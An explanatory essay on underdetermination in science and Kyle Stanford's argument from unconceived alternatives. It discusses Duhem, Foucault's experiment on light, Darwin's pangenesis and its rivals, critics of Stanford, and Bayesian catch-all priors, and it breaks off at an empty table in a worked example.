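# Unconceived Alternatives and Accepting a Hypothesis That Has Passed a Test

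## What a passed test shows and what it leaves open

A hypothesis passes a test when the result agrees with what the hypothesis, together with some background assumptions, predicted. A pass is some evidence for the hypothesis, but a *rival*, meaning a hypothesis incompatible with the one tested, may account for the same result. Scientists can often design a further test to distinguish a hypothesis from the rivals they know about, but they cannot deliberately do this for a rival that nobody has formulated.

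*Underdetermination* is the philosophical problem that the evidence available at a given time may not be enough to settle what to believe. A particularly difficult source of it is an *unconceived alternative*, a serious rival that nobody has yet put forward but that the present evidence supports about as well as the tested hypothesis. The question is what passing a test justifies when such rivals may exist.

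The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* starts with the example of a grocery bill. A friend spent exactly $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, and bought some of both. The friend could have bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. A guess of three oranges and four apples passes the test of predicting a $10 bill, but so do the other three combinations. The bill rules out everything except these four, and counting the fruit would identify the right one, because they contain nine, eight, seven and six pieces respectively.

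This problem is easier than most scientific ones because arithmetic supplies every possible answer. But the list is complete only if the friend bought only apples and oranges. Suppose the shop also sells melons at $3, and nobody thought of them. One melon, one orange and five apples also cost $10 and make seven pieces of fruit. The guess of three oranges and four apples could therefore match both the bill and the count, seem to be the only answer left, and still be wrong.

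### The logic of a pass

Let H be the hypothesis, E the predicted result, and A the *auxiliary assumptions*, the further beliefs (about an instrument, for example) that someone needs in order to derive E from H. A pass then has this form:

> If H and A are true, then E.
>
> E.

Inferring H from these two lines is a fallacy, which logicians call "affirming the consequent", because the first line does not rule out other explanations of E. The encyclopedia's example is a correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground. If the games make children aggressive, the correlation should appear. But it should also appear if aggressive children seek out violent games, or if bullying or neglect at home leads to both, so all three hypotheses pass the test if the correlation is found.

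A passed test also does not show that the auxiliary assumptions are true. A false hypothesis and a false assumption about the instrument can together yield a true prediction if their errors cancel.

A failed test looks more conclusive:

> If H and A are true, then E.
>
> Not E.

Here it does follow that H and A are not both true, but people usually want the stronger conclusion that H is false.

### Blame after a failure, rivals after a pass

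Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, gave the classic account of that weakness in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a book he published in 1906. He argued that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. They need a whole group of theories to derive the prediction, and more theory to run the instruments and interpret the readings. When the prediction fails, they learn that the group contains at least one error, but not where it is. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose from symptoms of the whole body, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one at a time.

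Astronomers have twice had to decide whether a wrong prediction was due to Newton's mechanics or to another assumption. When the predicted orbit of Uranus was wrong, they kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that the solar system had seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When the predicted orbit of Mercury was also wrong, astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but no such planet existed. The error was in Newton's theory, and the discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

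The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term *holist underdetermination* for this problem, in which the evidence does not settle which assumption to drop after a failed prediction. It distinguishes this from *contrastive underdetermination*, in which a body of evidence supports two or more incompatible hypotheses. Solving one problem would not solve the other. Even if we knew exactly which assumption to blame for a failure, several hypotheses could still fit everything observed. If we knew instead that only one hypothesis was well supported, and it later gave a false prediction when combined with others, we would still not know which of them to blame.

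Contrastive underdetermination is the kind of underdetermination that threatens a hypothesis that has passed a test, and the discovery of Neptune illustrates it well. In 1846 astronomers found the planet close to the position calculated from Newton's theory. This was about as impressive a pass as any theory has had, but Newton's theory was false. General relativity, which Einstein completed almost seventy years later, puts Neptune in the same place to any accuracy that an astronomer of 1846 could have checked.

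### How closely a rival can match

Rival hypotheses often match on a single test. This is usually harmless, since another test may distinguish them, as counting the fruit distinguished the four guesses.

A rival hypothesis may also match the tested one on all the evidence gathered so far. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar called this "transient" underdetermination, because later evidence may end it. People who worry about it often compare it to fitting curves. Infinitely many curves run through any finite set of points on a graph. Each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others, so no amount of data reduces the candidates to one. However, scientists seldom choose theories by drawing curves through points, and they wouldn't seriously consider most of the remaining curves.

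Two theories match most closely in their predictions when they are *empirically equivalent*, meaning that they agree about everything observable, including observations nobody has made. The standard example, from Bas van Fraassen, compares two versions of Newton's physics. One adds that the universe as a whole is at rest, and the other adds that it drifts at some constant speed in some direction. No measurement made from inside the universe could tell them apart.

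Empirical equivalence has received much of the attention because it could support a very general argument. Tulodziecki sets out the argument in two premises in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*. The first is that every scientific theory has incompatible rivals that are empirically equivalent to it. The second is that the only epistemic consideration in choosing between theories is whether they entail the observed evidence. If both are true, the evidence gives scientists no grounds for choosing the theories they do.

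Both premises can be challenged. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin pointed out that new instruments change what counts as observable, and that auxiliary assumptions change too, so theories that make the same observable predictions today may make different ones later. They also denied that equal predictions mean equal support, since a theory can gain support from its connections to other well-supported theories. Good examples of equivalent rivals are also hard to find outside highly mathematical physics. One can construct a rival to any theory by asserting that the theory is false but everything observable happens as if it were true. Like Descartes' deceiving demon, however, such a rival casts doubt on every belief, including the belief that there are apples in the bag, so it poses no special problem for science.

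A *serious* rival is one that working scientists would consider on its merits, and Tulodziecki insists that a hypothesis needs more than compatibility with the evidence to count as one. A sufficiently elaborate story about a faked moon landing can fit every photograph and rock sample, but the evidence still decisively favors the landing.

The worry about unconceived alternatives arises if a serious rival matches a theory on all the evidence available when someone has to decide whether to believe the theory. The two need not be empirically equivalent, and an experiment fifty years later may distinguish them. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from the history of science that such rivals usually exist.

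### Foucault's test of the speed of light

Duhem's main example was an experiment that many physicists thought had settled what light is. In the early nineteenth century there were two leading theories. The emission theory, descended from Newton, held that light consists of tiny projectiles. The wave theory, descended from Christiaan Huygens, held that it consists of vibrations travelling through a thin medium, the ether. Both could explain refraction, the bending of a ray as it enters water, but in opposite ways.

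Let *i* be the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the surface in air, and *r* the corresponding angle in water. The ray bends towards the perpendicular, so *r* is smaller than *i*, and the ratio sin *i* / sin *r* is always about 4/3. On Newton's account the water attracts the projectiles straight downwards as they reach it. Their speed along the surface stays the same while their downward speed increases, which gives

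> speed in water / speed in air = sin *i* / sin *r* ≈ 4/3.

On Huygens' account the part of the wave that enters the water first slows down, and the wave swings round, which gives

> speed in air / speed in water = sin *i* / sin *r* ≈ 4/3.

So light should be a third faster in water than in air if Newton was right, and a quarter slower if Huygens was.

In 1838 the physicist François Arago proposed using a rotating mirror to find out whether light travels faster in air or in water. Foucault got the experiment to work in 1850 and described it in his 1853 doctoral thesis, *Sur les vitesses relatives de la lumière dans l'air et dans l'eau*. Light strikes the spinning mirror, travels to a fixed mirror and comes back. By then the spinning mirror has turned slightly, so the returning light forms an image a little to one side, and the longer the trip takes, the further the image is displaced. Foucault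 sent light along two such paths, one through air and the other through a three-metre tube of water, which tinted its image green. For a mirror turning 500 times a second, the calculated displacements were 0.375 millimetres for the air image and 0.469 for the green one. With Newton's speeds, which make light faster in water, the same calculation would give about 0.30 for the green image. Foucault only had to see which image was displaced further, and at every speed and distance he tried it was the green one, which showed that light is slower in water.

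Arago had announced in advance that if the images fell one way, light was a body, and if they fell the other way, it was a wave. Foucault concluded more narrowly that the "system of emission" was incompatible with the facts.

Duhem thought Foucault was right to use the word "system", because the experiment refuted the combination of the projectile hypothesis and everything Newton and his successors had assumed about how matter acts on the projectiles. The error might lie in those assumptions. Duhem wrote that if physicists had thought it worth the effort, they would surely have built an optics of projectiles that agreed with Foucault's result.

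There is historical evidence for this. *De l'impossibilité de l'expérience cruciale en physique* (Morizot, 2023) examines four conceptions of light that scholars defended between 1637 and 1801, and finds for each at least one author who thought light sped up in water and another who thought it slowed down. Isaac Barrow, who taught Newton at Cambridge, thought light consisted of projectiles and that water slowed them. In his account, the side of a thick beam that enters the water first loses speed while the other side keeps going, so the beam turns towards the perpendicular. Robert Hooke thought light consisted of vibrations that travelled faster in water. Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water would therefore have agreed with Barrow's projectile theory and contradicted Hooke's vibration theory. By 1850 hardly anyone remembered these combinations. Newton's version had displaced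 the other projectile theories, and the surviving wave theories all agreed about the speed, so it was easy to suppose that the speed followed from the nature of light alone.

Still, shifting the blame to another assumption can create new problems. In 1927 Alexander Wood suggested saving Newton's projectile theory by supposing that a frictional force along the surface slows the projectiles. The historian A. I. Sabra later showed that this repair makes the ratio of the cosines constant instead of the ratio of the sines, so it gets refraction wrong. On Morizot's reading, Foucault's experiment ruled out projectiles that obey Newton's laws of motion, but not projectiles in general. Jean-Baptiste Biot, a leading defender of the emission theory, gave it up after the experiment. Duhem commented that logic did not compel Biot to do so, but that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

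### The third hypothesis

Duhem's other point is more important here, and it holds even when it is clear which assumption is to blame for a failed prediction. If Foucault had conclusively refuted the projectile hypothesis, that would have proved the wave hypothesis only if light had to be one or the other. In geometry, when one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true, but Duhem asked of physics, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" James Clerk Maxwell, he noted, had shown that light might equally well be a periodic electrical disturbance.

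Maxwell developed that theory in the 1860s, more than a decade after the experiment. It agrees with Foucault's result, and it was not on Arago's list. Light is still a wave in Maxwell's theory, so the old theory's supporters were at least half right. But they had also believed in a mechanical vibration of the ether, and the experiment gave them no way of knowing which half of their belief would last. Physicists also returned to particles, in the form of photons, and have since derived the law of refraction from them.

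Cassini (2015) thinks that Duhem went too far in calling crucial experiments impossible. An experimenter can describe the result in terms that do not presuppose either theory, so the result stays fairly stable even as later theorists reinterpret it. On this view, an experiment can confirm one theory and disconfirm its competitors without necessarily giving sufficient reason to accept or reject any of them. This is a fair correction to Duhem's rhetoric, but the point about third hypotheses still stands, because disconfirming the competitors under consideration does not disconfirm those that nobody has proposed.

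John Stuart Mill, also writing about the ether, had made the point more broadly in *A System of Logic*, decades before Duhem. He held that such a hypothesis is not probably true merely because it accounts for all the known phenomena. Two conflicting hypotheses sometimes do that tolerably well, and there are "probably a thousand more which are equally possible" that our minds, having met nothing similar in experience, "are unfitted to conceive" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Successful predictions of new facts did not impress Mill much either. He reasoned that if light follows the laws of an elastic fluid in many respects, it is no great surprise that it follows them in one more.

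Arago attempted an *eliminative inference*, which concludes that a hypothesis is true because its known rivals have failed. Duhem said this requires listing every hypothesis that could account for the phenomena and refuting all but one. Refuting hypotheses is ordinary scientific work. The weak step is the list, although background knowledge can sometimes show that it is complete. Mill's example was Newton's argument that the force on a planet points towards the Sun. Astronomers already knew that planets sweep out equal areas in equal times, and took it as established that some force was bending their paths. The only open question was the force's direction. Newton proved that a force in any other direction would give unequal areas, so passing the test amounted to a proof. Nobody had a comparable argument about what light could be, and the two hypotheses on the list were just the theories that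 physicists then had.

People may take different attitudes toward a hypothesis that has survived in this way. Someone who *believed* the wave theory in 1851 held that it was true. Someone who had a *degree of belief* in it gave it some probability between 0 and 1. Someone who *accepted* it adopted it as a basis for reasoning or action for some purpose, such as designing a lens, whether or not they believed that there was an ether.

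## The argument from unconceived alternatives

Mill and Duhem warned only that unimagined hypotheses might account for the facts. Kyle Stanford tried to show from the history of science that such hypotheses usually exist, mainly in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006), an article on one of the book's examples, he describes scientists' repeated failure to think of such hypotheses as the most substantial threat to *scientific realism*. Realists, as Stanford uses the word, hold that the central claims of our best theories are at least probably or approximately true.

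His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An eliminative inference is reliable only if the people making it have considered the serious rivals.
2. Scientists theorising about fundamental matters have repeatedly failed to conceive of serious rivals that their successors went on to accept.
3. Scientists who theorise about fundamental matters today are like their predecessors in the relevant respects.
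4. So eliminative inferences about fundamental matters are not reliable today.

The conclusion is that eliminating a theory's known rivals is not a good enough reason to believe it. It does not follow that any present theory is false. Stanford thinks scientists often reason by elimination, so he would withhold belief from most fundamental theories about parts of nature that are hard to reach, while still using them as instruments.

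An eliminative inference can have a true conclusion even if the person making it overlooked a serious rival. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022) gives the example of a track in a garden. Where there are no wolves, a gardener can safely infer from the track's shape that a dog made it. If wolves have moved into the area and the gardener has never considered that possibility, the same inference is unreliable, even if a dog did make the track. Stanford asks for slightly more than the first premise states. He wants people to be reasonably sure that they have considered the most likely rivals, and someone might have considered them all without having any grounds for thinking so.

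The overlooked rival also has to differ substantially from the accepted theory. If it only adds a small correction, those who missed it still believe something approximately true, which is all that realists claim.

### How it differs from earlier arguments

Lawrence Sklar, who described transient underdetermination in the 1970s, assumed that vast numbers of respectable hypotheses had not yet occurred to anyone. Stanford criticises him for giving no argument for this. Stanford says the bare possibility of a rival should not stop anyone from believing a well-supported theory, so a critic needs evidence that rivals exist. He adds that the predicament must be *recurrent*, because scientists could wait for later evidence to eliminate a single unnoticed rival. They have a lasting problem only if some unnoticed rival, not necessarily the same one, exists every time they decide whether to believe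 a theory.

Another argument, the *pessimistic induction*, is that scientists will probably reject today's theories because they have rejected many successful theories before. Larry Laudan published a famous list of such theories in 1981. Realists can answer that the comparison is unfair because today's theories are more precise and make better predictions than the ones on the list. Stanford generalizes about scientists instead of theories. Quantum mechanics may be a far better theory than anything in Newton's *Principia*, but it is less plausible that today's physicists are more imaginative than Newton.

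Stanford also avoids relying on rivals that philosophers construct. André Kukla gives recipes for turning any theory into a rival of itself, for instance by saying that the world obeys it only while someone is observing. Stanford puts these recipes in the same class as Descartes' demon. He is also not worried by the versions of Newton's physics that give the universe different constant speeds. A Newtonian can decline to say how fast the universe is moving, and one who guessed wrong would still be right about almost everything else. The rivals in Stanford's argument are theories that scientists later adopted, so it is hard to dismiss them as philosophers' inventions.

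### Darwin, Galton and Weismann

Stanford took his detailed evidence from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. According to *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011), Stanford chose biology because he expected rival theories that scientists had missed to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. He chose a fairly recent period so that the theories would share basic assumptions with modern biology, such as the rejection of a special life force.

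Darwin published his hypothesis of *pangenesis* in 1868. He proposed that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive cells. Parents pass the gemmules on to their offspring, where they direct growth. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, list what the hypothesis explained. Children resemble their parents because they grow from their parents' gemmules. Darwin believed that children can also inherit changes a parent acquired during life, and the hypothesis explained this because gemmules from every part of the parent's body reach the reproductive cells. An animal can regrow a lost limb because gemmules gather at the wound. A trait can skip generations because gemmules can lie dormant. In public Darwin stressed that the hypothesis was provisional, but he wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that if it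 was stillborn it would reappear one day, "begotten by some other father".

On this theory the parent's body is a cause of the child's. Darwin missed the possibility that the two bodies resemble each other because they have a common cause:

> Pangenesis: parent's body → gemmules → child's body
>
> Common cause: hereditary material → parent's body, and the same material → child's body

Stanford finds no sign that Darwin considered a common cause and rejected it. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, proposed such a theory in 1875, and even then Darwin failed to see its merits. Stanford counts it as a serious rival because it was an equally promising explanation of what Darwin took to be the central facts, and because biologists later accepted a common-cause theory. The two theories were less evenly matched on acquired characteristics, which pangenesis explained easily. Galton thought the evidence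 for inheriting them was weaker, and kept a modified pangenesis as a minor supplement to account for them.

Galton called the whole collection of germs in a fertilised egg the *stirp*. Because a person can pass on ancestral features that he does not have himself, Galton inferred that the stirp contains many more germs than ever develop. He supposed that a few grow into the body while the rest stay latent, and that with rare exceptions only the latent ones reach the next generation. He assumed that a germ turns into the part of the body it is responsible for, regardless of the other germs present. So he did not consider that hereditary material might direct the building of an organ without turning into it, or that the effect of one unit might depend on others. Both ideas later became part of genetics.

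Nothing known in 1875 ruled out these possibilities, and the first would have helped Galton with a difficulty in his theory. It is hard to see why a child so often has the father's nose if making the father's nose uses up the germs for it.

The German biologist August Weismann wanted to explain how one fertilised egg gives rise to muscle, nerve and skin. He argued that the hereditary material must divide unequally as the embryo grows, so that each kind of cell ends up with only the portion it needs, which it then uses up. On his account, only the line of cells leading to eggs and sperm keeps the full set. Weismann did not conceive of what biologists now call gene regulation, in which every cell can carry a complete copy while different kinds of cell use different parts of it. Gene regulation explains just as well how cells with a common origin become different.

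Stanford also credits Weismann with successfully predicting that reproductive cells would receive half the parent cell's hereditary material. It is unclear how impressive this prediction was, because Edouard van Beneden had already observed the division in which the halving occurs.

Stanford's book also gives a longer list of cases without working through them. In chemistry the list runs from phlogiston to oxygen to Dalton's atoms, and in medicine from imbalances of the humours to bad air, contagion and germs. The list also covers mechanics, heat, electricity, light, embryology and the origin of species.

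### Were the missed theories serious at the time?

The claim about past scientists is worrying only if the rivals they missed were serious ones, and "serious" is hard to define. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* considers three possible definitions. If a serious rival must be one that the actual laws of nature make probable, then phlogiston, bad air and most of the other abandoned theories on the list do not qualify. Each field then supplies only one missed rival, the theory that scientists accept now. The result is the same if today's scientists decide which rivals were serious.

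A more promising proposal is that a rival was serious if the scientists of the time would have found it plausible. But then the historian has to work out how people would have reacted to a theory they had never heard of. Eighteenth-century physicists had none of the observations that led to the quantum theory of light, and might well have thought it absurd. Imagining that they also had the later evidence would not help, because enough extra evidence would make even Descartes' demon plausible.

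P. D. Magnus made a similar objection about mechanics. In *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, Sample (2015) reports Magnus's point that physicists abandoned Newton's theory partly because of new findings, so the evidence available to Kant did not support Newton's theory and Einstein's equally. Stanford replied in 2009 that his detailed cases come from a narrow period in which the scientists shared a common background. He added that if their scientific and cultural setting did stop past scientists from thinking of serious rivals to their theories, our own setting presumably does the same to us.

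The first reply works for Darwin, because Galton had much the same evidence and thought of a common-cause theory within seven years. A competent person of the time could evidently take such a theory seriously. The reply doesn't help with the longer list, where a century of new observations often separates the theories. The second reply gives us reason to doubt our ability to imagine alternatives, but it doesn't show that a serious rival exists.

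Another difficulty is deciding when a rival counts as "about as well confirmed". Stanford normally requires rough equality, but he says in a footnote that, strictly, a rival qualifies if the evidence had not effectively ruled it out. He acknowledges that there was no evidence on the points Weismann missed. He sees this as an advantage, because nobody can then say that biologists had evidential reasons for ignoring the alternative. Critics object that two ideas with no evidence behind them are equally well confirmed only in a trivial sense.

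The critics seem right about this. When a theory has little support, a rival can easily have as much, so finding unnoticed rivals to such theories is poor evidence that well-supported theories also have unnoticed rivals. Pangenesis was already out of date when it appeared. *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010) traces it to the 1840s and notes that it fitted the cell biology of that decade but not that of the 1860s.

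### Do missed rivals show that more exist?

Philip Kitcher's answer to worries about underdetermination was "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Stanford accepts something like this as an answer to people who merely point out that a rival is possible, but nobody could meet the demand for an unconceived alternative, because producing one would make it a conceived one. We can also have evidence that something exists without being able to point to it. If each new proofreader of a manuscript has found misprints that the earlier ones missed, there are probably more, and it would be silly for the author to deny this until somebody produced one. Stanford thinks the history of science gives us this sort of evidence for unconceived alternatives.

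Ruhmkorff grants for the sake of argument that individual scientists are bad at noticing serious rivals to a hypothesis, but he denies that such rivals therefore probably exist. Similarly, people may be bad at noticing tigers, but it does not follow that there are probably tigers around.

Suppose a field has exactly four serious theories, and scientists think of them one at a time. They accept the first, then replace it with the second when new evidence comes in, then the third, then the fourth. A historian looking back would find that scientists had missed a serious rival each time they accepted one of the first three theories. The historian might infer that they were missing one now, but would be wrong, because no serious theories would be left. If the field had four hundred serious theories, the record so far could look the same. Ruhmkorff points out that if serious theories are scarce,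 past failures are encouraging, because each one leaves fewer ways to be wrong.

Ruhmkorff also argues that Stanford's sample is biased. Stanford looked at theories that biologists later gave up, and their replacements were likely to be theories that nobody had thought of when the originals were accepted. To find out how often accepted theories have unconceived rivals, Stanford would need to include theories that have none, but neither side can identify any. A realist can't cite a current theory as a clear case, because the dispute is about whether current theories have such rivals. The three heredity theories also deal with the same phenomena and contradict one another, so at most one could have survived. Ruhmkorff concludes that the effective sample size is one. Even without this objection, three scientists working within about twenty-five years would be weak evidence for a claim about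 science in general.

This is the most damaging objection to the argument as Stanford presents it, but the historical record still has some value. Each time a theory was replaced, the field had at least one more serious theory than people knew about, and this has happened several times in mechanics. To judge how many misprints are left in a manuscript, it would help to know whether each proofreader was finding fewer than the last. If they had found forty, then twelve, then one, probably few would remain. Nobody has comparable figures for serious theories, and it would be difficult to agree on how to count them.

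In his book, Stanford replies to the hope that scientists will eventually run out of rival theories. The space of serious theories seems to have no definite boundary, and its members are hard to tell apart and count, so he has little confidence that any finite search would exhaust it. Ruhmkorff thinks Stanford would need evidence for this. It is the kind of assumption about unborn hypotheses that Stanford had criticised Sklar for making.

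Stanford could make a weaker claim, that even if scientists will one day have considered every serious rival, they won't know when that day has come, and so should not trust their eliminative inferences in the meantime. Ruhmkorff compares this to refusing to trust an investment manager who has succeeded with 999 portfolios and ruined one, on the grounds that yours might be the next failure. Whether to trust a method depends on how often it fails, and nobody knows how often eliminative inference fails. Stanford has said that he won't rest his case on the mere possibility of a rival, so by his own standards the possibility that scientists have missed one is not a reason for distrust.

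But Ruhmkorff does not think realists have won. To infer that a theory is true because its known rivals have failed, they need a reason to think that serious unknown rivals are unlikely, and he says they have not given one. The first premise can therefore still count against this inference if it requires people to have *grounds* for thinking that they have covered the serious rivals. This supports stopping short of full belief, which is a weaker conclusion than Stanford's claim that such rivals probably exist. How far short people should stop depends on the probability that all the known hypotheses are false.

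### Believing part of a theory

Anjan Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, grants that scientists have not thought of all the promising alternatives, and says this should be news to no one who has been paying attention. But he thinks realists can accept this. They already had to answer the pessimistic induction, and many did so by believing only those parts of a theory that its successors are likely to keep. If they can identify those parts, it does not matter if nobody has yet conceived of the successor. He concludes that Stanford's argument is "something of a novel red herring".

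Stanford has two objections to this strategy. First, the victory would be Pyrrhic, since realists would have to give up so much of each theory that they could no longer trust what it says about the world in the way they had hoped. Second, realists pick out the reliable parts with hindsight. It is easy to say now that Fresnel, who developed the wave theory of light, was right about the equations and wrong about the ether. Realists need a criterion that they could have applied in Fresnel's day and can apply to current theories.

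Chakravartty's criterion is that people should believe in properties that they can manipulate systematically because they have detailed causal knowledge of them. Thomson, Millikan, Rutherford and Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all of them believed in negative charge, and experimenters could use that property to produce predictable effects. Similarly, experimenters could control the intensities of the light reflected and refracted when a beam meets a surface, which Fresnel's equations describe. Maxwell's theory kept those equations, and the ether later disappeared from physics. Someone who applied this criterion in 1851 could have believed the equations and suspended judgment about the ether.

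This is a reasonable answer to the objection about hindsight, although it should also be tried on cases that philosophers did not pick for their known outcomes. It also concedes a good deal, since many people who believed the wave theory also believed in the ether, and Chakravartty's realist would have told them not to. Chakravartty also says that no sophisticated realist would have been especially committed to the theories of Darwin, Galton and Weismann, because nobody could manipulate gemmules or anything else they postulated.

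### Evidence that a cause exists

Many biologists of the time were not committed to pangenesis either. Novick and Scholl agree with Stanford that it is dangerous to believe in something only because it would explain a lot. But they argue that biologists already knew this and had a stricter standard. Before believing in a cause, the biologists wanted evidence, other than its power to explain, that it existed and could produce effects of the relevant kind. Philosophers call such a cause a *vera causa*, or true cause.

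George Henry Lewes, a critic whom Darwin thought fair, applied this standard in 1868. He said that pangenesis grouped the facts together better than any previous attempt, but was "hypothetical throughout". Natural selection, by contrast, rested on demonstrable facts about variation and the struggle for existence. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino pointed out that nobody had shown that gemmules existed, had the affinities Darwin gave them, or could multiply by dividing. In the following century, geneticists made the same complaint about Weismann's particles.

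Lewes and Delpino, like Darwin, do not seem to have thought of gene regulation, so they are not evidence that past scientists were good at finding rival hypotheses. But this oversight did not mislead them, because they had not inferred that pangenesis was true. Stanford's cases are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about how often scientific communities have been misled by failing to conceive of alternatives.

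Novick and Scholl then describe how biologists came to believe in a physical basis for heredity. By 1910 the idea that chromosomes carry the hereditary factors explained a great deal, but the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan still had doubts. His colleague Calvin Bridges provided the evidence that convinced many people. When a white-eyed female fruit fly mates with a red-eyed male, the daughters normally have red eyes and the sons white, but a few daughters have white eyes and a few sons red. Bridges suggested that the mother's two X chromosomes had sometimes failed to separate, so that some eggs received both and others neither. Under the microscope, the white-eyed daughters had two X chromosomes and a Y, as his hypothesis required. Eggs from the same mothers differed in which X chromosomes they carried, and the flies' eye colour differed accordingly.

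The case for DNA was similar. In 1944 Oswald Avery's group reported that a DNA extract from a dangerous strain of pneumonia bacteria could give a harmless strain the capsule that makes the bacteria dangerous, and that the change was heritable. Sceptics suspected that a little protein in the extract was responsible. The group showed that an enzyme known to destroy DNA but not protein stopped the effect, and by 1955 researchers had reduced the protein to at most 0.02 percent. One sceptic, Cooper, suggested that even this trace might be causing the change, with the DNA only protecting it. The enzyme would then stop the effect by destroying the DNA that protected the protein.

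Cooper's suggestion was a rival that accounted for all the results so far, so the stricter standard had not eliminated the problem of unconceived alternatives. Novick and Scholl say that the standard had narrowed the problem. The remaining rivals concerned contaminants, which biologists know how to look for, and the mechanism by which the extract worked. The extract would still transform bacteria whatever its mechanism. This seems right, and it suggests that people can be more confident that one thing causes another than about how it does so. It helps much less with a theory about the first moments of the universe, because nobody can add an ingredient and see what changes.

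### Are scientists better at finding rivals now?

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber objected to the comparison between past and present scientists. Even if individual scientists are no more imaginative than Darwin was, the scientific community is much larger and better connected than it was in 1868, and a community can find alternatives that each of its members would miss. Darwin's case gives this some support, since Galton soon thought of the alternative Darwin had missed.

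Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, replies that improvement is not enough for realists, who need scientists to have become so good at finding serious rivals that they can ignore any they have not found. He also argues that there has been no improvement, because three changes have made science more conservative. In the mid-nineteenth century, professionals began to replace wealthy amateurs, who had been free to pursue whatever they liked. After the Second World War, scientists increasingly had to persuade a panel of their peers to fund each project. And as projects have grown larger, younger scientists have spent more of their careers working on somebody else's ideas.

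His figures come from the US National Institutes of Health. The median age at which researchers with a PhD first received their own grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 and fewer than 17 percent in 2003. He also cites experiments on reviewers. In one, they gave higher ratings to a manuscript's methods when its conclusions agreed with their presumed views. In another, they rated invented studies of conventional treatments above studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong.

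Faster communication might not help as much as Godfrey-Smith hopes, either. Kevin Zollman's models of idealised scientific communities suggest that when information flows more freely, scientists agree sooner but are more likely to settle on a mistaken view.

Stanford concludes that today's communities are *more* vulnerable than earlier ones, but his evidence does not establish this. It shows that funders have become less willing to support young researchers, and gives some reason to think that reviewers dislike unorthodox work. It does not measure how many serious rivals scientists think of, and a field with a hundred times as many people might think of more of them even if each person were more cautious. Stanford admits that it is hard to weigh these changes against size, organisation and diversity. His first reply does not depend on the comparison, however, because a community could be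 much better than Darwin's at finding rivals and still miss some.

### Where the argument applies

Stanford objects only to some uses of eliminative inference. A technician who knows how computers work can find out why one has stopped by ruling out the possible causes. Someone who knows nothing about computers can't, because they don't know what the possible causes are. Stanford claims that scientists are in the second person's position when they theorise about remote domains.

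Remoteness in Stanford's sense is a matter of degree and depends on human powers of perception. Things can be remote because they are very small, very far away or long past, or because they happen too quickly or too slowly, so a quark is more remote than an amoeba. This differs from van Fraassen's distinction between what people can and cannot observe, and Stanford allows that some claims about unobservable things are safe. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, lists some conclusions that Stanford considers vulnerable, including that nothing can travel faster than light, that spiders and human beings have a common ancestor, and that life on Earth began with self-replicating molecules in a chemical soup. Given the criticisms above, it would be rash to treat such different claims alike. A claim about a remote domain can still have evidence from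 many independent sources.

If people can list every possible answer, as with the four combinations of apples and oranges that cost $10, the argument has little force. Ruhmkorff asks how anyone could tell which scientific fields are like this. He suggests looking for reasons, apart from the historical record, to think that serious rivals in a particular field are likely or unlikely. John Earman thinks a careful survey of the possibilities can sometimes make it improbable that a serious rival remains. Richard Boyd argues that a plausible theory must fit with other well-supported theories, which leaves only a limited number. Stanford rejects Earman's approach, and Konstantinou adds that terms like "plausible" and "most likely" are vague, so any method will leave borderline cases.

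Taking something for granted can also easily make a list of alternatives look complete. Newton's proof about the direction of the force on a planet seems as exhaustive as any in science, because it covered every possible direction, but it assumed that a force was bending the planet's path. In general relativity there is no such force, and the planet follows the straightest possible path through curved spacetime.

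## How far a passed test can raise a hypothesis's probability

*Bayes' rule* gives the probability that a hypothesis should have after a test, starting from the probability it had before. Let P(H) be the *prior*, the probability of H before anyone knows the result, and let P(H | E) be the *posterior*, its probability given the result E. Then

> P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The probability of a hypothesis H after a test is its prior probability multiplied by how probable H made the result, divided by how probable the result was overall. A hypothesis gains most when it made the result very probable and the result was otherwise improbable. *Bayesians* treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by this rule.

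The difficult term is P(E), the overall probability of the result. To calculate it, one multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability that it gives to E and adds up the products. The sum has to cover every possibility, including hypotheses that nobody has thought of. Bayesians can cover those with a *catch-all*, the claim that every hypothesis formulated so far is false. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) credits the philosopher Abner Shimony with using it in 1970 to let scientists keep an open mind. Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior, but the reason is easier to see after trying to give it one.

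### A worked example

Suppose that H has a prior of 0.5, its two known rivals have 0.2 and 0.1, and the catch-all has the remaining 0.2. H predicts a certain result for sure, and both known rivals rule it out. Let *q* be the probability of the result if the catch-all is true. If H passes the test, then

> P(E) = (0.5 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.1 × 0) + (0.2 × *q*) = 0.5 + 0.2*q*
>
> P(H | E) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2*q*).

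| *q* | H after the pass | Catch-all after the pass |
|---|---|---|
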